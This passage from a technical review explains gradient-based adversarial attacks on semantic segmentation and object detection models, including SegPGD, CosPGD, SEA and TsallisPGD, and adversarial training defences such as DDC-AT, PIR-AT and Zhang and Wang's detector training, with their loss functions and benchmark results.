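$N$ is the number of pixels, $t$ is the current iteration and $T$ is the total number of iterations. At the first iteration, λ is 0 and only correctly classified pixels count. Halfway through, a correct pixel has three times the weight of a wrong one. By the end, λ is almost 0.5 and the weights are nearly equal, so the loss is nearly ordinary cross-entropy. Gu and colleagues found that this schedule worked better than a fixed λ.

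Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object to SegPGD's hard split because it gives the same weight to pixels with true-class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99. A pixel's weight also changes abruptly when it crosses the boundary, which can make the gradient's direction fluctuate. CosPGD instead uses a smooth weight, the cosine of the angle between a pixel's vector of predicted class probabilities, $\mathbf{p}$, and the correct answer, a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. This equals $p/\|\mathbf{p}\|$, where $p$ is the true-class probability. It is about 0.01 for the misclassified pixel in the example and 0.99 for the correctly classified one.

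In tests of DeepLabV3 on PASCAL VOC, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255 and 100 iterations, PGD reduced mIoU to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost zero. In one image, PGD and SegPGD made the model assign nearly every pixel to a single class, but the predictions stayed correct in the region that belonged to that class. CosPGD changed the predictions in that region as well.

A weak attack can also produce the wrong robustness ranking. After three iterations of SegPGD, PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3, but from five iterations onwards DeepLabV3 looked more robust. With CosPGD, Agnihotri and colleagues got this later ranking after three iterations.

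Croce and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between the model's predicted distribution and the correct one by comparing each with their average. Unlike cross-entropy, it has an upper limit, and its gradient shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches zero. Confidently wrong pixels therefore lose their influence without any mask, which leaves more of the gradient to the other pixels. The same property would be a handicap in an attack on a classifier, because an image that starts out confidently wrong gives no gradient.

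The most recent of these losses has an adjustable parameter. TsallisPGD, by Matyasko and colleagues, uses the Tsallis cross-entropy:

$$L_q(p) = \frac{1 - p^{1-q}}{1-q}$$

The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^{1-q}$. As $q$ approaches 1, the factor approaches 1 and the loss approaches cross-entropy. With $q = -1$, the factor is $p^2$, which is 0.0001 for the wrong pixel and 0.81 for the right one. The gradient lengths change from 1.40 and 0.14 to 0.00014 and 0.115, so the right pixel has about 800 times the influence of the wrong one.

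The parameter also sets which pixels count most. In a two-class model, the gradient is longest at

$$p^{*} = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

This is 0.75 for $q = -2$, 0.5 for $q = 0$ and 0 for ordinary cross-entropy. With more classes, the formula gives the peak of a lower bound on the gradient's length.

The table shows each loss applied to the two example pixels. PGD uses only the sign of the summed gradient, so only the ratio within each row matters. In the CosPGD row, the gradient is computed with the weight held constant.

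| Loss | Gradient length, wrong pixel (p = 0.01) | Gradient length, right pixel (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.14 |
| SegPGD, first iteration | 0 | 0.14 |
| SegPGD, last iteration | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| CosPGD | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.032 | 0.048 |
| Tsallis, q = −1 | 0.00014 | 0.115 |

The best way to weight pixels depends on the perturbation budget. On a robust PASCAL VOC model, the Jensen–Shannon loss was slightly stronger than masked cross-entropy at 4/255, leaving 88.7% of pixels correct compared with 89.2%. At 12/255, masked cross-entropy was much stronger, leaving 31.5% correct compared with 38.6%. Croce and colleagues suggest that with a large budget, misclassified pixels end up far from the decision boundary and seldom revert, so the attack can safely ignore them, whereas with a small budget, many stay close to the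 boundary and the attack has to keep them misclassified.

Matyasko and colleagues found a similar pattern for $q$. On a robust model of the same design, the best fixed value they tried was 0.5 at 4/255, 0 at 8/255 and −1 at 12/255. They therefore increase $q$ steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack. The attack first focuses on confidently correct pixels and, like SegPGD, ends with ordinary cross-entropy. They chose this schedule from six candidates on separate validation images and then used it for every model and budget.

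### A loss aimed at mIoU

The losses so far give equal weight to pixels that the model is equally confident about. An attack can lower pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly, by concentrating on large classes such as road or background. The mIoU counts every class equally, so an attack on it should give more weight to pixels from rare classes.

The difficulty is that, with pixels pooled over the whole test set, the effect of changing one image depends on the results for all the others. This rules out attacking the images one at a time. Croce and colleagues get around this with an upper bound. For any class,

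$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN} \;\le\; \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \text{class accuracy}$$

because dropping the false positives makes the denominator smaller. In the earlier example with an IoU of 50%, the model found 60 of the 100 true pixels, so the class accuracy is 60%. If the attack pushes class accuracy to zero, the IoU must fall to zero too.

The denominator of class accuracy is just the number of pixels that truly belong to the class, $N_s$ for class $s$, and no attack can change it. Averaged over $K$ classes, the bound becomes

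$$\text{mIoU} \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

This is a sum over correct pixels, with each pixel of class $s$ weighted by $1/N_s$, so the attacker can work on each image separately. If road has 100 times as many pixels as traffic signs, one traffic sign pixel counts as much as 100 road pixels. The balanced loss is masked cross-entropy with these weights. Croce and colleagues take the class sizes from the training set to avoid using test set information.

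On the robust PASCAL VOC model at 12/255, the balanced loss left more pixels correct than ordinary masking did (36.9% against 31.5%), but it reduced mIoU further, to 6.7% compared with 10.3% for masking. An attack chosen to minimise one metric can therefore overstate a model's robustness on the other.

### How SEA combines the attacks

SEA attacks each image three times, once each with masked cross-entropy, balanced masked cross-entropy and the Jensen–Shannon loss. Each run takes 300 iterations of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

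Croce and colleagues noticed that attacks sometimes got stuck regardless of the loss, even though a larger budget would eventually bring accuracy down to zero. They therefore start with a budget larger than the allowed ε and shrink it. Of the 300 iterations, the first 90 use a budget of 2ε, the next 90 use 1.5ε and the last 120 use ε. At each change, the attack clips the perturbation to the new limit and continues from there, so the final perturbation stays within ε. In nearly every comparison, this worked better than 300 iterations at a constant budget or three fresh starts of 100 iterations each.

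The last step is to choose among the three results. For pixel accuracy, SEA takes the most damaging perturbation for each image. For mIoU, the best choice for one image again depends on the choices for all the others. With three candidates for each of the 1,449 images in the PASCAL VOC validation set, there are $3^{1449}$ combinations, far too many to check.

SEA uses a greedy search instead, starting with whichever attack gives the lowest mIoU when applied to every image. It then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack if that lowers the overall mIoU. It repeats this until no switch helps, usually after five to ten rounds. The search may miss the worst combination, so the true worst-case mIoU can be a little lower than the reported figure. It takes little time because it only needs the pixel counts from each attack.

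SEA also includes background pixels, which many segmentation evaluations leave out. Croce and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to expect an attacker to alter only the other pixels. They train their models to recognise background as its own class.

### How much the new attacks reveal

Croce and colleagues compared SEA with SegPGD and CosPGD on six models, with three budgets for each. The gap between SEA and SegPGD was largest on a PASCAL VOC model trained with PIR-AT, a form of adversarial training that starts from a robust backbone. At a budget of 12/255, this model's pixel accuracy was 45.3% under SegPGD and 28.1% under SEA, and its mIoU was 15.8% and 5.5%, respectively.

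The accuracy gap was much smaller where the same model was more robust, at 2.5 points for 8/255 and 0.1 points for 4/255. Each run had 300 iterations, but SEA makes three runs and so used about three times as much computation as SegPGD. Masked cross-entropy alone, which used the same amount of computation as SegPGD, reduced accuracy to 31.5%.

The losses don't account for the whole difference either, because Croce and colleagues ran SegPGD and CosPGD with ordinary PGD but ran their own losses with APGD and the shrinking budget. Matyasko and colleagues later ran all the losses with both improvements. The table shows pixel accuracy at 12/255 on a robust PASCAL VOC model of the same design, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

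| Attack | Croce and colleagues | Matyasko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | – | 53.1% |
| CosPGD | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| SegPGD | 45.3% | 35.9% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 36.9% | – |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| TsallisPGD | – | 30.7% |
| SEA (three runs) | 28.1% | – |

The two sets of results agree closely for the Jensen–Shannon and masked losses, which used the same optimiser in both, so it is reasonable to compare the rest. The better optimiser accounts for 9.4 points of the 17.2-point gap between SegPGD and SEA. Switching from SegPGD's loss to masked cross-entropy accounts for another 4.4, and combining three runs accounts for the last 3.4. The better optimiser strengthened CosPGD by 22 points, moving it from well behind SegPGD to slightly ahead.

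The weighting of pixels still matters a great deal. With the same optimiser and shrinking budget, and a single run of 300 iterations, accuracy was 53.1% under cross-entropy and 30.7% under TsallisPGD. Most of that gain comes from no longer concentrating on misclassified pixels. Masking also achieves this, and TsallisPGD lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points more than masking did.

TsallisPGD's advantage is consistency, as it gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for it, in 16 of 21 combinations of model and budget. It was weaker than masking on a Cityscapes model trained with DDC-AT, another form of adversarial training, where it left 4.1% of pixels correct at 1/255 and masking left 2.7%. A single run also doesn't replace an ensemble, since combining several fixed values of $q$ brought the PASCAL VOC model down to 27.2%, slightly below SEA's figure.

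These results largely contradict the early view that segmentation is inherently more robust, which Matyasko and colleagues call a "mistaken belief". A normally trained UPerNet, a more recent segmentation model, labelled 93.4% of clean PASCAL VOC pixels correctly. With a budget of only 1/255, SEA reduced this to 4.9% and the model's mIoU to 0.6%. Comparing segmentation directly with classification is still awkward, because a segmentation model, unlike a classifier, can be partly right about an image. Mao and colleagues' argument is consistent with the observation that an attacker needs more iterations to change every label, but this only increases the computation required and doesn't prevent the attack.

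### The missing black-box attack

A test like SEA gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, since a stronger attack may exist. More iterations of the same attack are unlikely to change the score much, as going from 300 to 500 lowered accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Different random starting points also made little difference.

The larger gap is that all three of SEA's attacks rely on the model's gradients. AutoAttack, the standard test for image classifiers, also includes a black-box attack, which needs only the model's outputs and so can expose defences that work by gradient masking. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that SEA may overestimate the robustness of such defences, and leave designing an efficient black-box attack for segmentation to future work.

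They consider this a minor problem for adversarially trained models, which typically don't mask their gradients. As a check, they computed perturbations on other models and transferred them to a robust model for ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes of objects and surfaces. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the strongest transferred attack left 63.1% of pixels correctly classified, compared with 33.3% under SEA. If the model had masked its gradients, the transferred attack might well have been stronger than SEA, as transferred attacks were for Arnab and colleagues' network with a CRF.

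## DDC-AT and PIR-AT, two ways of training segmentation models on attacked images

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on clean images. The first researchers to apply it thoroughly to segmentation tried to avoid this loss by training on a mix of clean and attacked images. Their method, DDC-AT, seemed to work, but stronger attacks later reduced its models' accuracy almost to zero. A later method, PIR-AT, trains only on attacked images and starts from a backbone that already resists attack. Its models have stayed much more accurate under attack, although the method seems to protect large objects more than small ones.

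### How DDC-AT divides the pixels

Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020), in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, began with a baseline in which they attacked half of the images in each training batch and left the other half clean. They kept the clean half to protect accuracy on ordinary images, which they had found were harder to learn with adversarial training.

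DDC-AT keeps the half-clean batches but treats pixels differently depending on whether an attack changes their predicted labels. If a pixel keeps its label, its clean and attacked versions are similar to the network, and the same layers can learn both. If the label changes, the pixel probably lies near a decision boundary. Xu and colleagues argue that the two versions are then too different for the same layers to learn together at first.

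During training, the network therefore has three branches on top of a shared backbone:

- The main branch labels every pixel of the attacked images, and the clean pixels whose labels survive the attack.
- The auxiliary branch labels the clean pixels whose labels change under attack.
- The mask branch predicts which clean pixels should go to the auxiliary branch.

The network's combined output is

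$$o = p \odot o_{aux} + (1-p) \odot o_{main}$$

where $p$ is the mask branch's decision for each pixel (1 for auxiliary, 0 for main) and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Each training step works as follows:

1. Attack the batch using the main branch's loss. The attack is three steps of PGD without a random start, with a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 0.03, or slightly under 8/255.
2. Compare the combined output for the clean and attacked versions of each image. Pixels whose labels differ get a 1 in the mask branch's target, and all others get a 0. For attacked images the target is 0 everywhere.
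3. Assemble a batch that is half clean and half attacked. Each pixel's cross-entropy loss trains the branch that the mask branch chose for it.
4. Train the mask branch on its targets.

As the network becomes more resistant, fewer labels change under attack and more clean pixels move to the main branch. By the end of training, the auxiliary branch receives almost no pixels. The developer then removes it and the mask branch, so the finished model is as fast as an ordinary one.

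The table shows the mIoU that Xu and colleagues reported for PSPNet, averaged over repeated training runs. The attack is the one used in training, but with six steps.

| Training | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.9 | 5.4 | 74.6 | 2.1 |
| Half-clean batches | 74.3 | 27.9 | 69.0 | 25.8 |
| DDC-AT | 76.0 | 33.8 | 71.7 | 28.7 |

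DDC-AT lowered clean mIoU on PASCAL VOC by less than one point and appeared to raise mIoU under attack by 28 points. Its lead over the simple baseline was less certain, because the attacked VOC scores had standard deviations of 3 to 4 points between runs. Xu and colleagues also tried 10 and 20 attack steps. The scores changed by no more than 2.5 points, which they took as a sign that the attack had nearly reached full strength.

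### Re-testing the half-clean models

Gu and colleagues found that PGD with many more steps greatly lowered the scores of these models, so they trained on a stronger attack, SegPGD. Their method, SegPGD-AT, also splits each batch in half, but attacks one half with three or seven steps of SegPGD. They advised against the single-step training that saves time with classifiers, because one step changes too few of a segmentation model's predicted labels to produce a useful training example. The seven-step version reportedly scored 74.5% mIoU on clean VOC images and 17.0% under 100 iterations of SegPGD at 8/255.

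DDC-AT failed against the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). Croce and colleagues tested a DDC-AT PSPNet that correctly labelled 92.8% of pixels in clean VOC images. At a perturbation size of 2/255, about a quarter of the budget used in training, SEA reduced its pixel accuracy to 0.2% and its mIoU to 0.1%, and at 8/255 it reduced both to zero.

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, were suspicious of these segmentation models' high clean accuracy, because the models seemed to have become robust with almost no loss of it. They ran ten attacks on 22 adversarially trained models, with perturbations of up to 8/255, and kept the most damaging result for each image.

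Twelve of the 22 models were trained with DDC-AT, PGD or SegPGD on batches in which half the images were clean. Under attack, none of them classified more than 0.51% of pixels correctly or reached an mIoU above 0.12%. The table shows some of the results for PSPNet, with the clean score before the attacked score.

| Training | VOC accuracy | VOC mIoU | Cityscapes accuracy | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
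| Normal | 91.9 / 0.0 | 68.9 / 0.0 | 93.1 / 0.0 | 66.3 / 0.0 |
| DDC-AT | 91.4 / 0.0 | 67.5 / 0.0 | 92.8 / 0.0 | 63.9 / 0.0 |
| SegPGD-AT, half-clean | 88.2 / 0.2 | 51.6 / 0.0 | 91.8 / 0.0 | 59.7 / 0.0 |
| SegPGD-AT, all attacked | 79.1 / 46.2 | 23.3 / 5.9 | 83.3 / 69.8 | 31.2 / 20.3 |

The original SegPGD-AT weights were not public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained new models with the original code and reported results for those. They also prepared the images differently from the earlier papers, which cut each image into overlapping tiles and averaged the predictions. When they followed the earlier procedures, they reproduced the published scores.

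They also looked for the smallest perturbation that defeats each model. DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT resisted perturbations below about 0.5/255, compared with 0.25/255 for a normally trained model. Both limits are smaller than one colour level in an ordinary image file, so the improvement has no practical value.

Training on attacked images alone gave some real resistance, but the last model in the table lost about two thirds of its clean mIoU on VOC and half on Cityscapes. Its 79.1% accuracy on VOC is only about 5 points higher than a model would get by labelling every pixel as background, which would give 74% accuracy and an mIoU of about 3.5%. On non-background pixels, the trained model was right 38.5% of the time on clean images and 9.1% under attack.

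### Why one attack isn't enough

The ten attacks included four from an early version of SEA, which had four losses instead of the final three. Two others, PAdam-CE and PAdam-Cos, were new. They replace PGD's update with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel value. PAdam-CE uses cross-entropy, and PAdam-Cos is designed to make the network's raw scores point away from the correct labels.

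Three of the older methods, including ALMAProx and Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), search for the smallest perturbation that achieves a set amount of damage. ALMAProx, for example, aims to mislabel 99% of pixels. Halmosi and colleagues clipped any of these perturbations that exceeded 8/255 to that limit.

The table gives the image-wise mIoU of DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes under some of the attacks. The two right-hand columns are for models trained only on attacked images.

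| Attack | Normal | DDC-AT | PGD, all attacked | SegPGD, all attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 49.6 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
| DAG, step 0.001 | 5.5 | 45.3 | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| DAG, step 0.003 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| ALMAProx | 1.9 | 1.4 | 30.9 | 30.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.7 | 0.7 | 17.2 | 25.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1.5 | 1.0 | 18.1 | 26.2 |
| PAdam-CE | 1.4 | 1.1 | 20.7 | 23.1 |
| PAdam-Cos | 0.0 | 0.6 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
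| Worst of all ten | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.9 | 21.8 |

Seven of the ten attacks brought the DDC-AT model below 3%, but DAG with the smaller step lowered its score by only 4 points. That same attack cut the undefended model from 51.2% to 5.5%, so a researcher who used no other attack would have concluded that DDC-AT was an excellent defence.

The strongest single attack also differed for each model. It was PAdam-Cos for DDC-AT, the attack using the Jensen–Shannon loss for the model trained on PGD, and PAdam-CE for the model trained on SegPGD. PAdam-CE's success is surprising because plain cross-entropy is a poor choice for PGD on segmentation models. For each of the two more robust models, combining all ten attacks lowered the score 1.3 points further than the best single attack did. The larger benefit of a varied set is that the tester doesn't have to guess which attack will work.

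### Attackers who see only the labels

All these attacks use the model's gradients. DDC-AT may still offer some protection against an attacker who can only submit images and see the resulting labels. Song, Go and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SegPAR* with an attack that sets each colour channel of a chosen pixel to 0 or 255. The attack aims to alter no more than about 5% of the image and can query the model up to 1,000 times per image.

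SegPAR chooses which pixels to attack using a small network trained by reinforcement learning during the attack. It searches the region of each predicted class separately, because a search over the whole image tends to concentrate its queries on a few easy areas. The reward is +1 for each pixel that newly loses its original label and −1 for each pixel that regains it. Earlier methods rewarded any change of label, including changes back to the original.

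The table shows mIoU before and after the attack.

| Model | Cityscapes | VOC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3, undefended | 79.8 → 10.1 | 86.1 → 23.8 |
| DeepLabv3, ordinary adversarial training | 69.3 → 39.4 | 77.5 → 32.6 |
| DeepLabv3, DDC-AT | 71.0 → 42.8 | 82.8 → 29.7 |
| PSPNet, undefended | 79.3 → 5.7 | 86.0 → 24.0 |
| PSPNet, ordinary adversarial training | 67.7 → 38.4 | 89.1 → 33.2 |
| PSPNet, DDC-AT | 71.4 → 40.5 | 83.5 → 38.2 |

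On Cityscapes, the DDC-AT models scored more than 30 points higher under attack than undefended models. On VOC, the advantage was only 6 points for DeepLabv3 and 14 for PSPNet. Ordinary adversarial training did nearly as well as DDC-AT on Cityscapes and slightly better in one of the two VOC comparisons, so the extra branches seem to help little.

Song and colleagues suggest that image size partly explains the difference between datasets, since a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to search. That can't be the whole explanation, because the undefended models were also tested on large Cityscapes images and lost even more there than on VOC. The comparison is also limited to 100 images per dataset, and the undefended models came from a different software library, so adversarial training may not be the only difference between them and the defended models. An undefended transformer model,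 SETR, kept 48.1% mIoU on Cityscapes, more than either DDC-AT model.

### EroSeg-AT and the same old test

Researchers still propose training methods that mix clean and attacked images. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces EroSeg-AT, which adds the loss on each clean image to the loss on its attacked version. Its attack, EroSeg, starts with the pixels that are easiest to change and spreads to the others.

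EroSeg counts only correctly labelled pixels whose confidence is below a threshold, which rises with each step $t$:

$$\tau_t = 1 - (1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}$$

With the chosen $\tau_0 = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.8$, the threshold is 0.91 at the first step, 0.96 at the second and 0.98 at the third. The reasoning is that a segmentation model uses context to correct isolated errors, so the attack should mislabel the uncertain pixels first to remove the support for their more confident neighbours. The loss also weights object pixels at 0.7 and background pixels at 0.3.

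In its published tests, EroSeg-AT did better than training on PGD, SegPGD or CosPGD. A PSPNet trained with EroSeg-AT using seven attack steps scored 63.3% mIoU on clean VOC images and 21.9% under 20 steps of PGD. The same network trained on PGD scored 56.2% and 18.0%.

However, the tests were weak. They used only PGD with 10 and 20 steps and C&W, an older attack designed for classifiers. The PSPNet's score fell from 32.7% to 21.9% between 10 and 20 steps of PGD, so it would probably have kept falling with more. The EroSeg attack would have been a harder test, since it brought undefended models below 3% within ten steps while PGD left them at about 8%, but the comparison of trained models doesn't include it. DDC-AT also had a respectable score under a few attack steps before SEA reduced it to zero. Without a test as strong as SEA, the results show only that EroSeg-AT resists short attacks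 better than the other methods.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Croce and colleagues blame the failure of earlier methods on the difficulty of attacking a segmentation model. They needed up to five attack steps and far more epochs (passes through the training data) than normal training requires.

PIR-AT (Pre-trained ImageNet Robust Models AT) reduces this computation by taking the segmentation model's initial backbone from a classifier that had adversarial training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, instead of one trained on clean images. The rest of the model starts from random weights, as usual.

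A classifier with an ordinary ConvNeXt-T backbone, a modern convolutional network, labels 80.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, but none under attack at 4/255. With a robust ConvNeXt-T backbone, it labels 72.7% of clean images and 49.5% of attacked images correctly. Other researchers had already published robust classifiers like this, so developers can use one without training it themselves.

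After that, PIR-AT is ordinary adversarial training. It attacks every image in the batch with five steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, within a budget of 4/255. Croce and colleagues also tried training on SEA's losses but saw no improvement. The Jensen–Shannon loss, for example, gives less weight to confidently wrong pixels, which training most needs to correct.

The table compares normal and robust starting points for UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone on VOC. Each pair of scores gives pixel accuracy and then mIoU, with SEA as the attack. The cost column is the number of epochs times one more than the number of attack steps, so 50 epochs of normal training, which has no attack steps, would be listed as 50.

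| Start | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 50 | 150 | 93.4 / 77.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 50.2 / 21.0 |
| Normal | 2 | 300 | 900 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 44.1 / 16.6 |
| Normal | 5 | 50 | 300 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
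| Normal | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |

With two attack steps and 50 epochs, training worked only with a robust initialization. Under attacks of size 4/255, the model with a robust initialization classified 86.7% of pixels correctly, compared with 2.6% for the model with a normal one. The second model was trained only on attacked images, so excluding clean images is not enough to make a model robust.

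A robust start mainly saves training time. With five attack steps, models with a normal start needed 300 epochs to reach the scores that models with a robust start reached in 50. On the harder ADE20K dataset, a robust start and 32 epochs left 56.2% of pixels correct at an attack strength of 4/255, compared with 52.2% for a normal start and 128 epochs.

PIR-AT's best VOC scores also depend heavily on the newer network, UPerNet. With the earlier methods' network, a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, PIR-AT got 50.6% of pixels right under attack at 8/255, and its mIoU was 11.2%, compared with 34.6% for the UPerNet. That is still far above DDC-AT's zero, but its mIoU on clean images was 68.9%, about 7 points lower than DDC-AT's.

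As is usual with adversarial training, the method lowers accuracy on clean images. The UPerNet lost only about 2 points of clean mIoU on VOC compared with normal training, but on ADE20K its clean mIoU fell from 41.1% to 31.7%. Attacking the ADE20K model with SEA at 8/255 reduced its mIoU further, to 4.9%.

### Large objects and small ones

PIR-AT did much better than the half-clean methods when Halmosi and colleagues tested it. They call it "SEA-AT", although SEA is used only for testing. Under their ten attacks at 8/255, the model with the ConvNeXt-T ("tiny") backbone classified 71.8% of pixels correctly and had an mIoU of 32.8%. Croce and colleagues had reported 71.7% and 34.6%, so the extra attacks made little difference.

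The disagreement is about how to measure mIoU. Halmosi and colleagues computed both the usual class-wise mIoU, which pools pixels over the whole test set, and an image-wise mIoU, which averages the scores of individual images.

| Model, on VOC | Accuracy | Class-wise mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIR-AT, tiny | 92.8 → 71.8 | 72.1 → 32.8 | 74.1 → 13.2 |
| PIR-AT, small | 93.1 → 70.6 | 73.5 → 32.7 | 75.1 → 12.9 |
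| SegPGD-AT on PSPNet, all attacked | 79.1 → 46.2 | 23.3 → 5.9 | 36.1 → 13.3 |

The PIR-AT models' class-wise and image-wise scores are nearly the same on clean images. Under attack, the tiny model keeps 45% of its class-wise score but only 18% of its image-wise score. By the image-wise measure, it does no better than the SegPGD-AT model, which scores far lower on everything else.

Class-wise and image-wise IoU can differ widely. Suppose that one image contains a bird of 9,000 pixels and another a bird of 100 pixels, and that an attack removes the small bird from the prediction but leaves the large one perfectly segmented. Pooling the pixels gives 9,000 correct out of 9,100, so the class-wise IoU for birds is 98.9%, even though the attack succeeded on one of the two images. The image-wise IoU is the average of the separate scores, 100% and 0%, which is 50%.

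Halmosi and colleagues conclude that PIR-AT models protect large objects but leave small ones vulnerable, which they call a size bias. Their example images of birds fit this conclusion. The attacks removed the small birds entirely from the predicted segmentation, while a large bird remained partly visible, especially in the output of the tiny PIR-AT model.

This evidence is suggestive but indirect, since they did not report accuracy separately for small and large objects. Stray pixels could also explain part of the gap. Suppose a model labels the background and a bird with an IoU of 90% each, but an attack adds a few pixels of "cow", "sheep" and "dog", which each have an IoU of zero. If the average includes every class in either the truth or the prediction, the image's score drops from 90% to 36%, whatever the size of the bird. If each class's IoU were instead computed from pixels pooled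 over the whole test set, those few pixels would hardly change the score.

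## Training object detectors on attacked images

Adversarial training is more complicated for object detectors than for segmentation models, because a detector learns both to classify and to locate objects, and an attack can target either task. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) was one of the first attempts. Its detector kept part of its accuracy under attack, but its accuracy on clean images fell by a third. Later researchers changed the training attack or added components to the detector. These changes either made little difference or failed against a better attack, while starting from a robust backbone helped much more.

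### Two losses with conflicting gradients

For many detectors, the training loss is a sum of two parts:

$$L = L_{cls} + L_{loc}$$

The classification loss $L_{cls}$ is usually a cross-entropy over the classes. The localisation loss $L_{loc}$ grows with the error in the four numbers that define each box.

The classification and localisation losses depend on the same backbone, so an attack on one also affects the other. Zhang and Wang showed this on SSD, a one-stage detector, by taking a single gradient step on one loss at a time. Attacking the classification loss also made the boxes less accurate, and attacking the localisation loss also caused more class errors.

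However, Zhang and Wang compared the gradients of the classification and localisation losses at each pixel value and found that they don't fully agree in size or direction. Suppose raising a pixel value by one level would increase the classification loss by 3 and reduce the localisation loss by 2. An attack on the total loss would raise the value, because the total rises by 1, but this would also make the predicted boxes slightly better. If the localisation loss fell by 4 instead, the attack would lower the value, which would reduce the classification loss. An attack on the total loss can therefore be a poor attack on both tasks.

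### Training on the more damaging attack

Zhang and Wang's method avoids this compromise by attacking each loss separately. It processes each training image as follows:

1. Move the image to a random point within the perturbation budget.
2. From there, take one step of size ε that raises the classification loss, and clip the result to the budget.
3. From the same random point, take one step of size ε that raises the localisation loss, and clip it in the same way.
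4. Compute the total loss on both attacked images and keep the image with the higher loss.
5. Update the weights to reduce the total loss on that image.

In the notation of adversarial training, this is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x' \in S_{cls} \cup S_{loc}} L(\theta, x', y)$$

where $S_{cls}$ contains the images within the budget that maximise the classification loss, and $S_{loc}$ contains those that maximise the localisation loss. In theory this makes the training attack weaker, because the worst image for the total loss may lie in neither set. Any benefit would have to come from the practical side of training, where a single gradient step doesn't find the true maximum.

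The main tests used SSD with a VGG backbone, images of 300 × 300 pixels and a budget of 8/255. Zhang and Wang trained every model from random weights on about 16,000 PASCAL VOC images and tested it on 4,952 others. The table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. RAP, an attack from other researchers, combines a classification loss with a localisation loss.

| Training attack | Clean | Attack on classification | Attack on localisation | DAG | RAP |
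|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Classification loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Localisation loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Total loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| More damaging of the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

Choosing the more damaging attack gave the best or nearly the best score under every attack. Training on the total loss did worse in every comparison. On COCO, the method raised SSD's mAP under RAP from 2.8% to 16.5% but lowered its mAP on clean images from 39.8% to 27.8%.

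Later tests did not confirm that Zhang and Wang's method works better than training on the total loss. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, trained SSD both ways and attacked the classification loss with a better-tuned PGD. Zhang and Wang's method scored 19.6%, and training on the total loss scored 20.7%. On Faster R-CNN, the scores were 18.2% and 19.0%. The two gradients may well conflict, but working around the conflict did not make either detector more robust.

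### Balancing the classes in an image

Objects in the same image also compete for the attacker's gradient. If nine boxes contain people and one contains a dog, the people supply nine tenths of the terms in the average loss. A single object can also dominate, because its loss has no upper limit. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, proposed a method called CWAT that deals with both problems. It caps each object's classification and localisation losses at 6, then averages within each class before averaging over classes:

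$$L_{cw} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\left[\hat{l}_{cls}(j) + \hat{l}_{loc}(j)\right]$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes in the image, $n_c$ is the number of boxes of class $c$, and the hats mark capped losses. The dog now has half the weight. The balanced loss in the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) follows the same principle but counts pixels over a whole training set. CWAT uses its balanced loss only to compute the perturbation and updates the detector's weights with the ordinary loss.

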